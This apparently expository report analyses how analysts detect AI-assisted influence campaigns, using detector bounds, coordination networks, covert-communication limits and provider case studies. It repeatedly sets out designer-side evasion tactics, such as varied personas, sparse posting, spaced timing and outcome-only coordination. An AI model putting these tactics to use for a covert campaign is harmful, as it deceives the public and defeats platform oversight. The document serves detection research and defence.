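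**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots the catch rate against the false positive rate as the threshold for flagging a text changes.

At any threshold, the catch rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, because the flagged texts are one set and TV is the largest possible gap for any set. The best conceivable curve therefore runs a height of TV above the diagonal until it reaches 100%. The part of the unit square that it leaves uncovered is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, which gives the bound:

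AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.1, a detector's AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is barely better than guessing. A detector with a 1% false positive rate could catch at most 11% of machine texts, so a flag would have a likelihood ratio of at most 11. If one text in 10,000 is machine-written, a flag would raise the odds that a text is machine-written to at most about 1 in 900.

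The proof doesn't establish that TV is small in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that better models would write more like humans, and supported this with experiments in which larger versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, did. The newest results suggest that TV is large for ordinary AI output. A detector can catch 97% of machine texts with almost no false positives only if TV is at least about 0.97 for those texts. AI companies train their models to be useful assistants and don't train them to make their writing statistically indistinguishable from the public's.

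A designer who wants to stay hidden could train a model on the writing of the community it intends to join. The fine-tuned models in *When Detection Fails* are a modest version of this. The statistical scores failed to detect their text, but the trained classifier succeeded, which shows that the text still differed a lot from human writing. Nobody knows how much of that difference a much more capable designer could remove.

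### Does more text solve the problem?

The limit applies to the text an analyst examines at one time, and an account usually has several posts that can be examined together. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) showed that if the posts are independent draws from one source, even a tiny difference between human and machine text becomes detectable with enough posts. The number needed grows with the inverse square of that difference, measured as total variation distance, so halving the difference means collecting about four times as many posts.

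Suppose the only difference is that 55% of the machine's posts contain a dash, compared with 45% of human posts. TV is then 0.1. An analyst who counts dashes and accepts 1% false positives would get roughly these results:

| Posts from one account | Share of machine accounts caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 400 | 95% |

Chakraborty and colleagues also found that, on real text, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. They suggest Twitter accounts as the natural application, since an analyst can collect many posts from each account.

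The argument is sound for a talkative account that one model runs in one style. A careful designer can attack each of its premises.

Posts from one account are rarely independent, because they share a topic and a persona. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to dependent posts, but the analyst then needs more posts. The best possible detector also has to know what both human and machine writing look like. In the example above, the analyst knew to count dashes. A designer that gives each persona its own style, and changes styles over time, leaves the analyst with a few posts in each of many styles. Pooling the posts helps only as far as those styles share some difference from human writing.

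Posting little is an even simpler way to avoid detection. A thousand accounts with ten posts each produce 10,000 posts, which would be ample evidence if analysts knew that the accounts belonged together. Linking the accounts is a separate task that relies on signs of coordination between them. Until analysts have done it, they have only ten posts per account and catch about 4%. Posting less reduces a campaign's reach, although a campaign that works through private conversation may not need many public posts.

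The designer can also have people do the posting. If they write in their own words, the prose is human, and no amount of it will reveal a machine. The ideas may still reveal an AI's involvement. Desai and colleagues tested models on stories that people had written in their own words from an AI's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated 98% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon did so 30% of the time. These results may not carry over to posts that repeat one talking point, because such posts contain hardly any of the choices of plot and detail found in a short story.

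### Keeping detectors private

A designer who can query a detector freely can use its scores to train a system to produce text and behaviour that pass. Platforms therefore have a good reason to keep their detectors private. Account removals still give the designer some feedback, but it is slow, and it is ambiguous because platforms can also remove accounts over user complaints or payment problems.

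Keeping a detector secret protects it less than it used to, though. General-purpose models now match a leading commercial detector, and Desai and colleagues put the cost of using one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, at $27 per 1,000 documents. A campaign's designer can test against such a model and expect some of what works there to work against the platform's private system too. The bots in La Gatta and colleagues' experiment likewise trained in a simulation before they reached real participants. Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from checking how often the platform flags genuine people.

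Keeping a detector secret protects it better when the detector uses the platform's own records, such as how long an account's owner hesitates before replying, than when it uses public posts.

### AI writing without a campaign

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not identify influence campaigns on its own, because ordinary people also write with AI. Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 contained AI-modified text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) documents the use of AI among university applicants. On social media, people may use AI to translate a post, fix its grammar or sound more confident in an argument.

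Suppose every account in a campaign uses AI and so do 20% of genuine accounts. Proof that an account uses AI then has a likelihood ratio of only 5, which would raise the odds that it belongs to the campaign from 1:9,999 to about 1:2,000. The ratio will fall further as more genuine users adopt AI, even if the campaign's designer changes nothing.

Detectors also do worst on text that is partly human and partly AI, which includes much ordinary use. GPTZero and Pangram both have a "mixed" label for such text. In the admissions study, both tools rarely flagged essays from before ChatGPT as fully AI-written, but GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts. A platform that treated AI assistance as suspicious would therefore flag many honest users, and people writing in a second language would have particular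 reason to worry.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Schnell advises teachers to change the experiment when the finished text contains too little evidence. A teacher can question a student about an essay, for instance. Questioning a suspicious account by text would help analysts less, since a designer more capable than they are can answer their questions. It is better to ask for something the designer can't produce by thinking.

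Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set out the main proposal in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). A trusted issuer, such as a government, checks that each applicant is a real person and gives them only one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing their name. The cryptography also keeps websites and the issuer from linking a person's accounts across services. If a site allows only one account per credential, it is much harder for a single operator to open a thousand accounts there.

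Credentials work even if no one understands the designer's plan. However well an AI system writes, it can't turn up at an office in person, and it can't forge a digital signature unless it breaks the cryptography or steals a key. This advantage depends on how the issuer checks applicants. If the issuer only looks at a face on a webcam, it has to judge whether the image is real, and a more capable AI system may produce a better fake.

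World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans people's irises with a dedicated device instead of a webcam and issues them a digital ID. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting this data in Spain. Platforms may adopt simpler checks. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) cites a March 2026 news report that Reddit may soon ask to see users' faces to keep AI bots out.

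A conventional identity check shows that a person is behind an account and also ties the account to a legal name, which helps with attribution and lets a court hold someone responsible. It also creates a record that a government or a thief can misuse. Schroeder and colleagues point out that dissidents and whistleblowers rely on anonymity for their safety, that millions of people online have no identification, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously, repeating the verification periodically, and charging a symbolic subscription fee. Even a small fee would exclude some people too, but it would be a much bigger burden for someone running 1,000 accounts.

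Even a well-designed credential can't guarantee anonymity, because writing style can identify people. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments from the text alone, and 69% of those by users with more than 500 posts in the past year. A dissident could have an AI rewrite their posts, but this only partly hides the author and may make a genuine account look like a bot.

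Content provenance attaches proof to a file instead of an account. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program can add a signed record of an image's origin and edits. A valid signature shows that the record came from the holder of a particular key and nobody has altered it since. As Schnell notes, it doesn't establish that the recorded history is true or complete. A missing record is weak evidence of deception, because plenty of honest material has none. Provenance can expose a doctored photograph of a politician, but it does little against a campaign that mostly posts opinions.

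None of these methods shows that a person is acting independently. Every employee of the Internet Research Agency would have qualified for a personhood credential. An operator can also pay people to lend their credentials, or buy stolen ones. If renting a credential cost $50, a government could easily afford the $50,000 for 1,000 of them. It would be harder to recruit 1,000 real people, any of whom could expose the campaign.

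## Detecting coordination between accounts

A thousand accounts can each pass as a person, but their similarities can still expose them because they all work for the same client. If analysts can link the accounts, they can judge ten thousand posts together instead of ten at a time. Their main tool is the coordination network, a diagram in which a line joins any two accounts that behave more alike than independent people would be expected to.

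### Building a coordination network

The standard method comes from Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. In outline:

1. Choose an action that independent people would seldom share, such as reposting the same posts or using the same hashtags in the same order.
2. Record which accounts did it, and drop accounts with too little activity to judge.
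3. Score every pair of accounts by how far their records overlap. Popular items count for less, since it means little that two people mentioned the same celebrity.
4. Delete the weak links.
5. Pull out the groups that are still connected and read what they post.

In one case study, the team looked for accounts amplifying posts about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in the Syrian civil war. They started with 11,669 accounts and kept only the strongest 0.5% of links between them. Two groups stood out, one reposting attacks on the White Helmets and the other reposting messages supporting them. The method doesn't show whether either group was an influence campaign, so the last step is for a person to read the posts.

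Another case study used hashtags from the 2018 US midterm elections. The researchers expected that a campaign might paraphrase its messages with a language model but keep the hashtags that reach its audience. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, which posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president on its users' behalf after gun deaths. These accounts were certainly coordinated, but their owners had presumably signed up for the app.

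Analysts also have to decide how close in time two actions must be to count as coordinated. *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) tested windows from ten seconds to a day on reposts from 14 known campaigns. Short windows often produced groups made up almost entirely of campaign accounts, but almost never did so for an Armenian and a Venezuelan campaign. Longer windows caught slower campaigns but mixed in ordinary users who had reposted the same thing that day. A designer that is in no hurry can space out its accounts' reposts so that analysts have to use long windows, where their results are worst.

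Analysts often filter out weak links by keeping a fixed percentage of the strongest ones. Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5% or 1% in several case studies, while *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) kept one link in 100,000 among 49,333 accounts. This method always keeps some links, even if every account is independent. To tell whether the remaining links indicate coordination, analysts have to estimate how many would arise by chance.

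### Half a million pairs

A set of 1,000 accounts contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If a test wrongly links one independent pair in 10,000, it will produce about 50 false links. A set of 10,000 accounts contains nearly 50 million pairs, so the same test will produce about 5,000 false links, a hundred times as many for ten times the accounts.

The simplest remedy is a stricter test. To keep the chance of any false link among 1,000 accounts below 5%, analysts can divide 5% by the number of pairs, which allows an error rate of about one in 10 million per pair. A threshold this strict also discards many real links. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) uses a milder correction that limits the share of false links among those kept. The researchers estimated how often links would arise by chance by shuffling the records 1,000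 times while preserving each account's activity and each item's popularity.

Two independent accounts have up to about one chance in 1,001 of scoring higher than in all 1,000 shuffles. Among 499,500 independent pairs, nearly 500 could therefore get the most extreme result the shuffle test can give, and no later correction could separate them from real links.

Looking for groups of linked accounts would greatly reduce false positives if false links were independent. There are about 166 million ways to choose three accounts from 1,000. If each pair had an independent one in 10,000 chance of a false link, the expected number of trios in which all three accounts are falsely linked would be 166 million × (1/10,000)³, or about 0.0002. Three mutually linked accounts would then be strong evidence that something connects them. But false links are not independent, because one event can create thousands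 of them.

### Why fans, activists and breaking news look coordinated

If 200 people repost a news alert within a minute, they form 19,900 pairs that posted at nearly the same time, even if none of them has heard of the others. Share buttons on news sites add to the problem by giving everyone who clicks them the same text.

Fans and activists often coordinate openly. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of teenagers on TikTok who reserved tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa in June 2020 with no intention of going. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against this, because it involved no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook's users. In January 2021, small investors on Reddit coordinated to drive up the price of GameStop shares. A good coordination detector should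 flag both groups, but an analyst would be wrong to treat either flag as proof of an influence campaign.

Analysts need a null model, a rule for generating what independent users would have done. Mannocci and colleagues reviewed 125 papers and concluded that the field has no well-defined null models. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) shows how much the choice of model matters by applying four of them to 26 known operations on Twitter, across seven kinds of action, such as reposts, replies and hashtags.

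The two simplest models scatter actions evenly over a period, so daily rhythms and reactions to news both look suspicious. A third keeps each account's usual hours of activity. The fourth keeps the rise and fall of each item's popularity, so a crowd reacting to a viral post no longer counts as evidence of coordination. Depending on the model, detection should have been easy in 36% to 84% of cases, each case being one operation seen through one kind of action.

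A detection model that allows for more innocent causes of similar behaviour will also miss more of a campaign. If the campaign's designer makes its accounts react to the same news as everyone else, an analyst who allows for news will discount much of their coordination. But an analyst who doesn't allow for it will also flag ordinary users who are reacting to the news.

The same study found that a tight cluster is poor evidence of a campaign. Under the null model that keeps each account's usual hours, the signal in 51 cases was too weak to detect in theory. The main search method still found structure stronger than chance in 46 of them, but the typical group it returned contained none of the operation's accounts. With all seven kinds of action combined, a median of 4% to 22% of flagged accounts belonged to the operation, depending on the null model. Most of the others were ordinary users active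 together for some other reason.

### Accuracy on known campaigns

The field's main benchmark covers 26 influence campaigns. It includes accounts that Twitter identified as part of the campaigns, along with ordinary accounts that used the same hashtags on the same dates. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) tested 20 methods on this benchmark in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*. Methods that track one kind of action failed when a campaign relied on another. For instance, counting shared reposts missed the Iranian campaigns. Their own method, which combined four kinds of action and gave more weight to actions close together in time, had the best average rank for producing large groups made up mostly of campaign accounts.

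The best of those 20 methods had a median F1 score of 0.39, where 1 is perfect. In their later study, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä reached 0.62 using reposts alone, but only 0.40 across all seven kinds of action. Where their theory predicted that detection would be hard or impossible, the median was at most 0.04. They also told the method how many campaign accounts to look for, which an analyst would not know.

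Pote and colleagues ranked accounts without using that number. They scored each account by how many kinds of evidence linked it to a single other account, and got a median AUROC of 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5. Adding data on which app had sent each post raised the median to 0.64. X (formerly Twitter) has since stopped releasing that data.

All these figures come from Twitter. Pacheco and colleagues say their approach could work on Instagram or Facebook, which seems likely, but none of these studies measures accuracy on another platform or for a campaign that spans several platforms. Platform investigators probably do better because they have access to private records.

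The results may also overstate how well these methods work. Twitter had already caught every campaign in the benchmark, and took them down before language models were widely available. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä noticed that the crudest null models recovered the campaigns best, which suggests that the operators were not trying to blend into ordinary daily rhythms. They acknowledge that the way the ordinary accounts were sampled could also explain this. Either way, a median of 0.40 against careless operators is little evidence that these methods would work against a careful one.

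### How weak a signal analysts can detect

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä also worked out when any method could succeed. For each pair of accounts, they calculate a p-value, the probability that independent accounts would act at least as closely together in time as these two did. They turn it into a score:

score = −ln(p) − 1

Independent pairs average 0. Pairs inside the campaign average some higher number, the signal. A signal of 1 corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.14 (taking the geometric mean), compared with 0.37 for independent accounts. For a campaign hidden among 10,000 accounts, their formulas give approximately these limits:

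| Campaign accounts | Every test is unreliable below a signal of | A fast test works above a signal of |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

"Unreliable" here means that the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 34%. Between 0.31 and 1.0, the fast tests in the paper would miss the smaller campaign. Above about 0.43, analysts could detect it by checking every possible group of 100 accounts, but there are more than 10²⁴¹ such groups, so more computing power would barely help. A designer might therefore aim for the range between 0.31 and 1.0.

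Larger campaigns are much easier to detect. A campaign ten times larger has about a hundred times as many pairs of accounts within it, and a fast test can find it with a signal about 70 times weaker. Combining several kinds of action also helps. If a campaign coordinates equally in four independent ways, combining them halves the signal that analysts need. The gain was smaller in the real data because different accounts in an operation tended to coordinate through different actions.

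The formulas assume that the scores are independent and that the campaign is one uniform group. The clusters of ordinary users violate the first assumption, so detection is probably harder in practice than the table implies.

### Can a campaign hide completely?

Coordination detection rests on an argument that no campaign can hide completely:

1. Accounts that serve one goal depend on a common cause, namely the plan.
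2. That dependence leaves a statistical trace in what the accounts do.
3. With enough data, analysts can find the trace.

A designer could give every account its own behaviour and coordinate only the outcome. If it wanted a town to vote against a dam, one persona might be an angler worried about fish, another might complain about taxes, and a third might post mostly about football and mention the dam twice. The accounts would post at different hours and never use the same link or hashtag.

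The first premise holds, since one system runs all the accounts. But sincere opponents of the dam also have common causes, including the dam itself and the local newspaper. The argument helps analysts only if some dependence remains after they account for every public cause. In practice they can't list them all, which is the same problem they have with null models.

The second premise is true of the accounts' behaviour as a whole, but analysts may not measure the part that contains the trace. A network of shared links does not connect the angler and the taxpayer, because they share only an opinion that half the town also holds.

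Comparing accounts two at a time can also miss dependence. For example, two accounts might each toss a coin every day to decide whether to post, while a third posts when exactly one of them does. Any two of the three accounts look independent, but together they determine whether the remaining one posts. Analysts could test groups of three instead, but 1,000 accounts contain about 166 million such groups, and larger groups soon become too numerous to check.

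This independence has drawbacks for the designer. Central control is useful mainly because it lets a campaign react, and reactions are hard to disguise. If the client changed sides, hundreds of supposedly unrelated opponents of the dam would become supporters in the same week. The designer could spread the change over months or retire the accounts, but it would lose time or influence. Keeping the accounts varied probably takes work too, because the simulated agents that Orlando and colleagues studied grew more alike without being told to.

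The third premise depends on how long the campaign lasts. If two accounts' daily activity has a correlation of 0.5, analysts using the one-in-10-million standard that 1,000 accounts require would need about three months of data for an even chance of linking them. With a correlation of 0.1, they would need more than seven years, and the vote would be over by then. The designer can also change each account's habits during the campaign, so that older data no longer helps.

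If a tip gives analysts a list of 100 suspect accounts, they can run one test on the whole list instead of testing half a million pairs separately. The 100 accounts form 4,950 pairs, and an average correlation of 0.1 across them could become detectable within weeks. Analysts would still need a fair comparison group, such as other people in the town who post about the dam.

The operator of a centrally run campaign therefore has to hide some dependence between the accounts, and this gets harder as the campaign grows, lasts longer or reacts more quickly. Analysts may still miss some campaigns.

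### The square root law

Researchers have worked out how much hidden information a sender can get past a watcher. Ker (2007) published such a result for steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent such as a photograph. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved one for channels with random background noise, such as radio, in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*.

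The square root law limits how much a sender can hide from a watcher. Over n uses of the channel, the sender can hide a number of bits proportional to √n while the watcher does little better than guess whether anything was sent. If the sender tries to hide more than that, then as n grows, either the watcher will almost certainly detect the transmission or the intended receiver won't be able to read it. The sender and receiver must share a secret that the watcher lacks, and the sender must know a minimum level for the watcher's noise. A sender who doesn't know that minimum can hide even less.

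Chance variation in the number of critical posts grows with the square root of the total number of posts. Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts about an election, and each independently has a 50% chance of criticising the government. The number of critical posts will average 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A campaign that adds 50 critical posts shifts the count by one standard deviation. Even the best test based on this count would have a false alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to about 62%. If the campaign adds 200 posts, the sum falls to about 5%.

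With a million posts, the standard deviation is 500, so the campaign can add 500 posts at the same risk of detection. That is 10 times as many as it could hide among 10,000 posts, but only 0.05% of the traffic, down from 0.5%.

Applying this law to influence campaigns is an inference. The theorems are about sending bits through noise, whereas a campaign has to persuade people, and its posts aren't statistically independent. The reasoning still applies. If analysts know what normal activity looks like, the share of total activity that a campaign can hide in random variation shrinks as they collect more data.

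The law fails when analysts don't know what normal traffic looks like. Suppose the analysts in the example can't tell whether 50% or 53% of posts would normally be critical. Among a million posts, 30,000 extra critical ones could then go unnoticed. Collecting more posts doesn't narrow this 3-point margin, because the uncertainty is about the average itself, so a campaign could grow in proportion to the traffic and stay hidden. Analysts are likely to face this uncertainty during elections, wars and disasters, when last month's traffic is a poor guide to this week's and campaigns have the most to gain.

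Research on covert communication has found similar exceptions. *Fundamental Limits of Covert Communication over Classical-Quantum Channels* (2016) lists several regimes besides the square root law, including one where a sender can hide messages at a constant rate and one where it can't hide any. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) notes that a sender can also hide messages at a constant rate in the timing of items in a queue, if it shares a large enough secret with the receiver. *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (2014) shows that a sender benefits if the watcher doesn't know when to look.

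The law also fails if the designer can match normal traffic exactly. The total variation distance between the campaign and genuine activity is then zero, and no amount of data can distinguish them. The designer would have to reproduce everything the platform records, including how accounts relate to one another, without having seen most of those records. It would also have to avoid noticeably increasing total activity. A more capable designer can get closer to an exact match, and a well-funded one may know more about normal traffic than analysts outside the platform.

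### Staying hidden and having an effect

Most things that make a campaign harder to detect also make it weaker. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated online discussions of abortion among 200 artificial people and added AI agents that argued against the majority. Groups of 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, and 40 was the smallest number that did. A group of 40 also contains 780 pairs of agents that analysts could link, compared with 190 in a group of 20. When 80 agents posted in only one round out of eight, opinion returned almost to where it would have been without them.

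Language models played the people in this simulation, so the threshold of 40 may not hold in real communities. Results also varied widely by topic. Eighty agents raised opposition to capitalism by 33 percentage points and opposition to feminism by half a point. The basic trade-off is still plausible, because to look like a mass movement, a campaign needs many accounts saying compatible things at around the same time, and coordination networks are good at finding that pattern.

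Some campaigns can escape the trade-off, for example by using a few well-placed accounts. In another of He and colleagues' simulations, a single agent argued with 50 artificial people. 10.4% of these people ended up on its side when nobody could see its posts, and 42.9% did when everyone could. Coordination detection can't catch a lone account because there are no other accounts to link it to.

Evidence from real networks also suggests that an account's position in the network matters. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, found that coordinated accounts had limited influence on how posts spread during the 2019 UK election. They then modelled how far state-backed campaigns could spread content through repost networks. Several could spread it at least as far as the same number of accounts at the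 network's core. These results measure potential reach, not persuasion. Prominent accounts also attract more scrutiny.

A campaign can also avoid detection by spreading its activity over a longer period, though this helps less than it seems. By the square root law, a campaign that runs four times as long can hide only twice as much activity in total, so it has to halve its daily output. Running longer helps more if the effects outlast the activity. In He and colleagues' simulation, opinion quickly moved back when the agents left after 10 rounds, but when they left after 30, the result at round 50 was about the same as if they had stayed. Analysts who started looking after the agents left would have found changed opinions but no active campaign. A slow campaign can also become part of the traffic that analysts treat as normal, especially if they only compare this month with the last few.

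The hardest case for coordination detection is a campaign that recruits real people who then act sincerely. Suppose the designer's personas persuade 300 residents that the dam is a mistake and introduce them to each other. The residents start a group, agree on a hashtag and post together every evening. A coordination network would easily reveal their accounts, but an analyst who checked them would find real people expressing sincere opinions. Removing the accounts would silence a genuine movement, even though a hidden client had started it.

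By then the personas may have stopped posting, and the residents may behave in public like any other protest group. The remaining evidence is in how the residents were recruited: who first contacted them, from which accounts, and whether anyone paid for the leaflets.

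## Traces outside the posts: infrastructure, money, people and AI providers

If someone paid to print leaflets against the dam, the printer has an invoice and a bank has a record of the transfer. An influence campaign also buys domain names, server space, phone numbers, people's time and access to AI models. The suppliers keep records, mainly to get paid, and the campaign's designer can't alter them. A more capable designer can make the records harder to connect, but most of them will still exist. Analysts may not be able to get access to them, however.

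### Domains and borrowed names

The date on which a website's domain was registered is usually public, even if the owner's identity is private. A recent date is only a modest clue, since honest organisations start new websites every day, but it can undermine a cover story. The International Burke Institute presented itself as an expert community in Israel whose experts included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), ChatGPT users who were very likely in Russia were promoting the institute, and its domain was registered only in February 2025.

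The institute's articles were a worse mistake. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it credited to the wrong people. An article on migration appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. A designer with a good language model doesn't need to copy to save labour, because it can fill a website with original papers at almost no cost.

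Publishing original papers would not have solved the institute's problem with borrowed names. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of it. UNICEF denied being a partner. Anyone could have discovered this by asking the experts or UNICEF. A cleverer designer might invent experts instead, but then nobody would have met them, just as nobody had met the LKM network's reporters.

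Intelligence helps more with hiding the links between websites. Shared hosting exposed the LKM network. If a designer kept its sites separate, an analyst could still investigate each one through its registrar and host, but finding one would not automatically lead to the others.

### Payments

Even a small payment can expose an operator. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) begins with two invoices for AI subscriptions, each for a little over €20. The billing address, a building of tourist flats in Madrid, didn't help identify the operator. But the invoices also gave two email addresses, and other accounts connected with them led the researchers to a man who coordinated influence work in the Central African Republic for Politology. Politology was formerly the Wagner Group's influence arm and is now under Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.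 One invoice was in the name of a person who had worked at the French embassy in the Central African Republic and had recently been smeared by media outlets tied to Politology.

The researchers gave this information to both AI companies. OpenAI connected the subscriptions to a group of accounts used mostly to translate and summarise press coverage of the country. Any foreign correspondent might make the same requests, and All Eyes on Wagner points out that they are unlikely to trigger safeguards.

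All Eyes on Wagner also gave Anthropic the tip that exposed the Russian-speaking operator who had Claude write like a local journalist, a case Anthropic calls GTG-04001. The operator had also asked Claude for much more incriminating material, including forged government documents and contracts that required staff to be loyal to Russia. Anthropic had records of these conversations but needed the outside tip to find them.

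A more careful operator would not have used an email address derived from an old pseudonym or put a target's name on an invoice, but someone would still have had to pay for the subscriptions. Intermediaries make a payment harder to follow, although each one keeps records and employs people who may know what the money is for. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes a leak that named two Russian companies as alleged cover for the SVR's funding of Politology.

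Payments are among the hardest traces for a campaign to eliminate and for analysts to obtain. Banks and payment companies hold most payment records, and outside researchers can't compel them to share them. A bank also has no reason to question a €20 subscription.

### Staff who talk and staff who don't know

The leak came from a large organisation. Lautman reports that the investigators identified more than 60 Russian operatives. iStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) quotes a draft strategy in which the network's planners expected the SVR to help place Russian agents in the leadership of the UN mission in the Central African Republic. People write such plans down because their colleagues need to read them, and any of those colleagues could become a journalist's source.

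If each member of staff independently has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year with 60 staff is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. With 300 staff it is 95%, and with three it is 3%. Real leaks are not independent, since one badly run office can produce several disgruntled employees, but the number of people who know the secret still matters. An AI system that replaces 57 of 60 staff therefore makes a leak less likely, even if its work is no better than theirs.

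Operators can also hire people without telling them who is behind the work. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian campaign in Latin America that the company calls "Dark Clark". Its operators used a fake identity, Mia Clark, to hire and pay researchers for a centre that supposedly studied relations between India and Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI as saying that these employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". Much of what the centre published appeared to be their original research.

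Employees like these are useful to a campaign's designer because they pass every test of whether a real person is behind the work and can't reveal a client they have never heard of. But they know who hired them, how they were paid and which topics their employer wanted, and they may want to help investigators once they learn they have been deceived. A more capable AI system could probably play Mia Clark better, perhaps on video calls, and so delay their discovery of the deception.

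Campaigns also create witnesses when they act outside social media. The Dark Clark operators posed as education officials in Peru and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how one such event led to a Polish news report and then a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI put the campaign in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, its highest rating so far for a campaign it had disrupted. The campaign reached that rating largely by fooling institutions, and any school that received the email could have phoned the real authority to check.

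### What an AI company can see

An AI company may see a campaign while the operators are choosing targets and inventing personas, weeks before the posts appear and a social media platform would usually encounter it. In the nine influence cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, users had asked Claude for doctrine manuals, lists of targets, staff contracts and systems for managing fake identities. Anthropic found seven of the nine through its own detection systems and investigations, and the other two through tips, one from All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI.

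Many operators tell the model things they would never post. In the case Anthropic calls GTG-34001, the users of three accounts planned campaigns for Iranian state propaganda bodies. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so they hid their location with virtual private networks (VPNs) and verified their accounts with foreign phone numbers. But they repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institutions they worked for and what their roles were. Some of the documents they produced had their institution's branding in the footer.

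This was careless, but it served a purpose. Operators get better help from a model when they explain who they are and what the work is for, and a plan written for a ministry has to look like a ministry plan. An operator who reveals less to an AI service gets less useful help or has to do more of the work by hand. A more capable designer needs less help from anyone else's model, so it can reveal less.

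The language of the prompts can also help expose a campaign. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes users who wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese asking for comments in the voice of ordinary Americans whose electricity bills had risen because of data centres. Many real Americans write to ChatGPT in Chinese, so the language alone proves little. But the users also uploaded work reports about building believable personas, keeping backup accounts and preventing platforms from noticing coordination. OpenAI concluded that they were probably a team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments.

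Work reports recur in these cases because, as in most organisations, the people who pay for a campaign can't easily see whether anyone is doing the work. The Dark Clark operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and only a minority of their work with it involved fake material. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that they wanted a shortcut and that "it helped get them caught".

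The reports are better evidence of what operators intended than of what they achieved. OpenAI found that the Dark Clark team took credit for events it had nothing to do with. An analyst who believed the reports would overestimate the campaign's impact and might attribute somebody else's work to it.

Searching for campaigns in this way also means monitoring conversations that users regard as private. Innocent work can look like a campaign. In a Kenyan case, Anthropic found an operator using one template to produce batches of political tweets and advertising for shops. The same request could come from a legitimate marketing agency, a novelist or a researcher who studies propaganda. A company that bans accounts for such prompts alone will ban some of these people.

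### Where the company's view ends

Anthropic says it loses visibility once a campaign goes live. One man in Bangladesh used Claude to produce at least 1,500 fabricated headlines and 300 false stories for livestreams aimed at rural voters. Anthropic saw in detail how he produced the material and later found matching videos on several platforms, but could not identify all the channels that published it.

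An AI provider can misjudge a campaign's importance as well as miss parts of it. OpenAI originally rated an operation called Stop News as Category Three, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that research by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and by other outside investigators showed that the partnerships were probably fictional.

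An AI company also sees only the tasks that operators bring to it. The Burke Institute's operators wrote social media posts with ChatGPT, but they did not use OpenAI's models for the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI discovered the institute because the posts linked to it, and shared what it knew with Meta, which then took action on Facebook and Instagram. Investigators found the whole campaign through one small task the operators had given to ChatGPT, but a designer who kept the promotion and the website further apart would have made this less likely.

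When operators use several companies' models, each company sees only part of the operation. In its October 2025 threat report, OpenAI describes reading Anthropic's report on an operation and then linking that operation to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Companies could make such links faster by exchanging account details directly, and to some extent they do. But the exchange is voluntary, and it works best when both companies already have something suspicious to compare.

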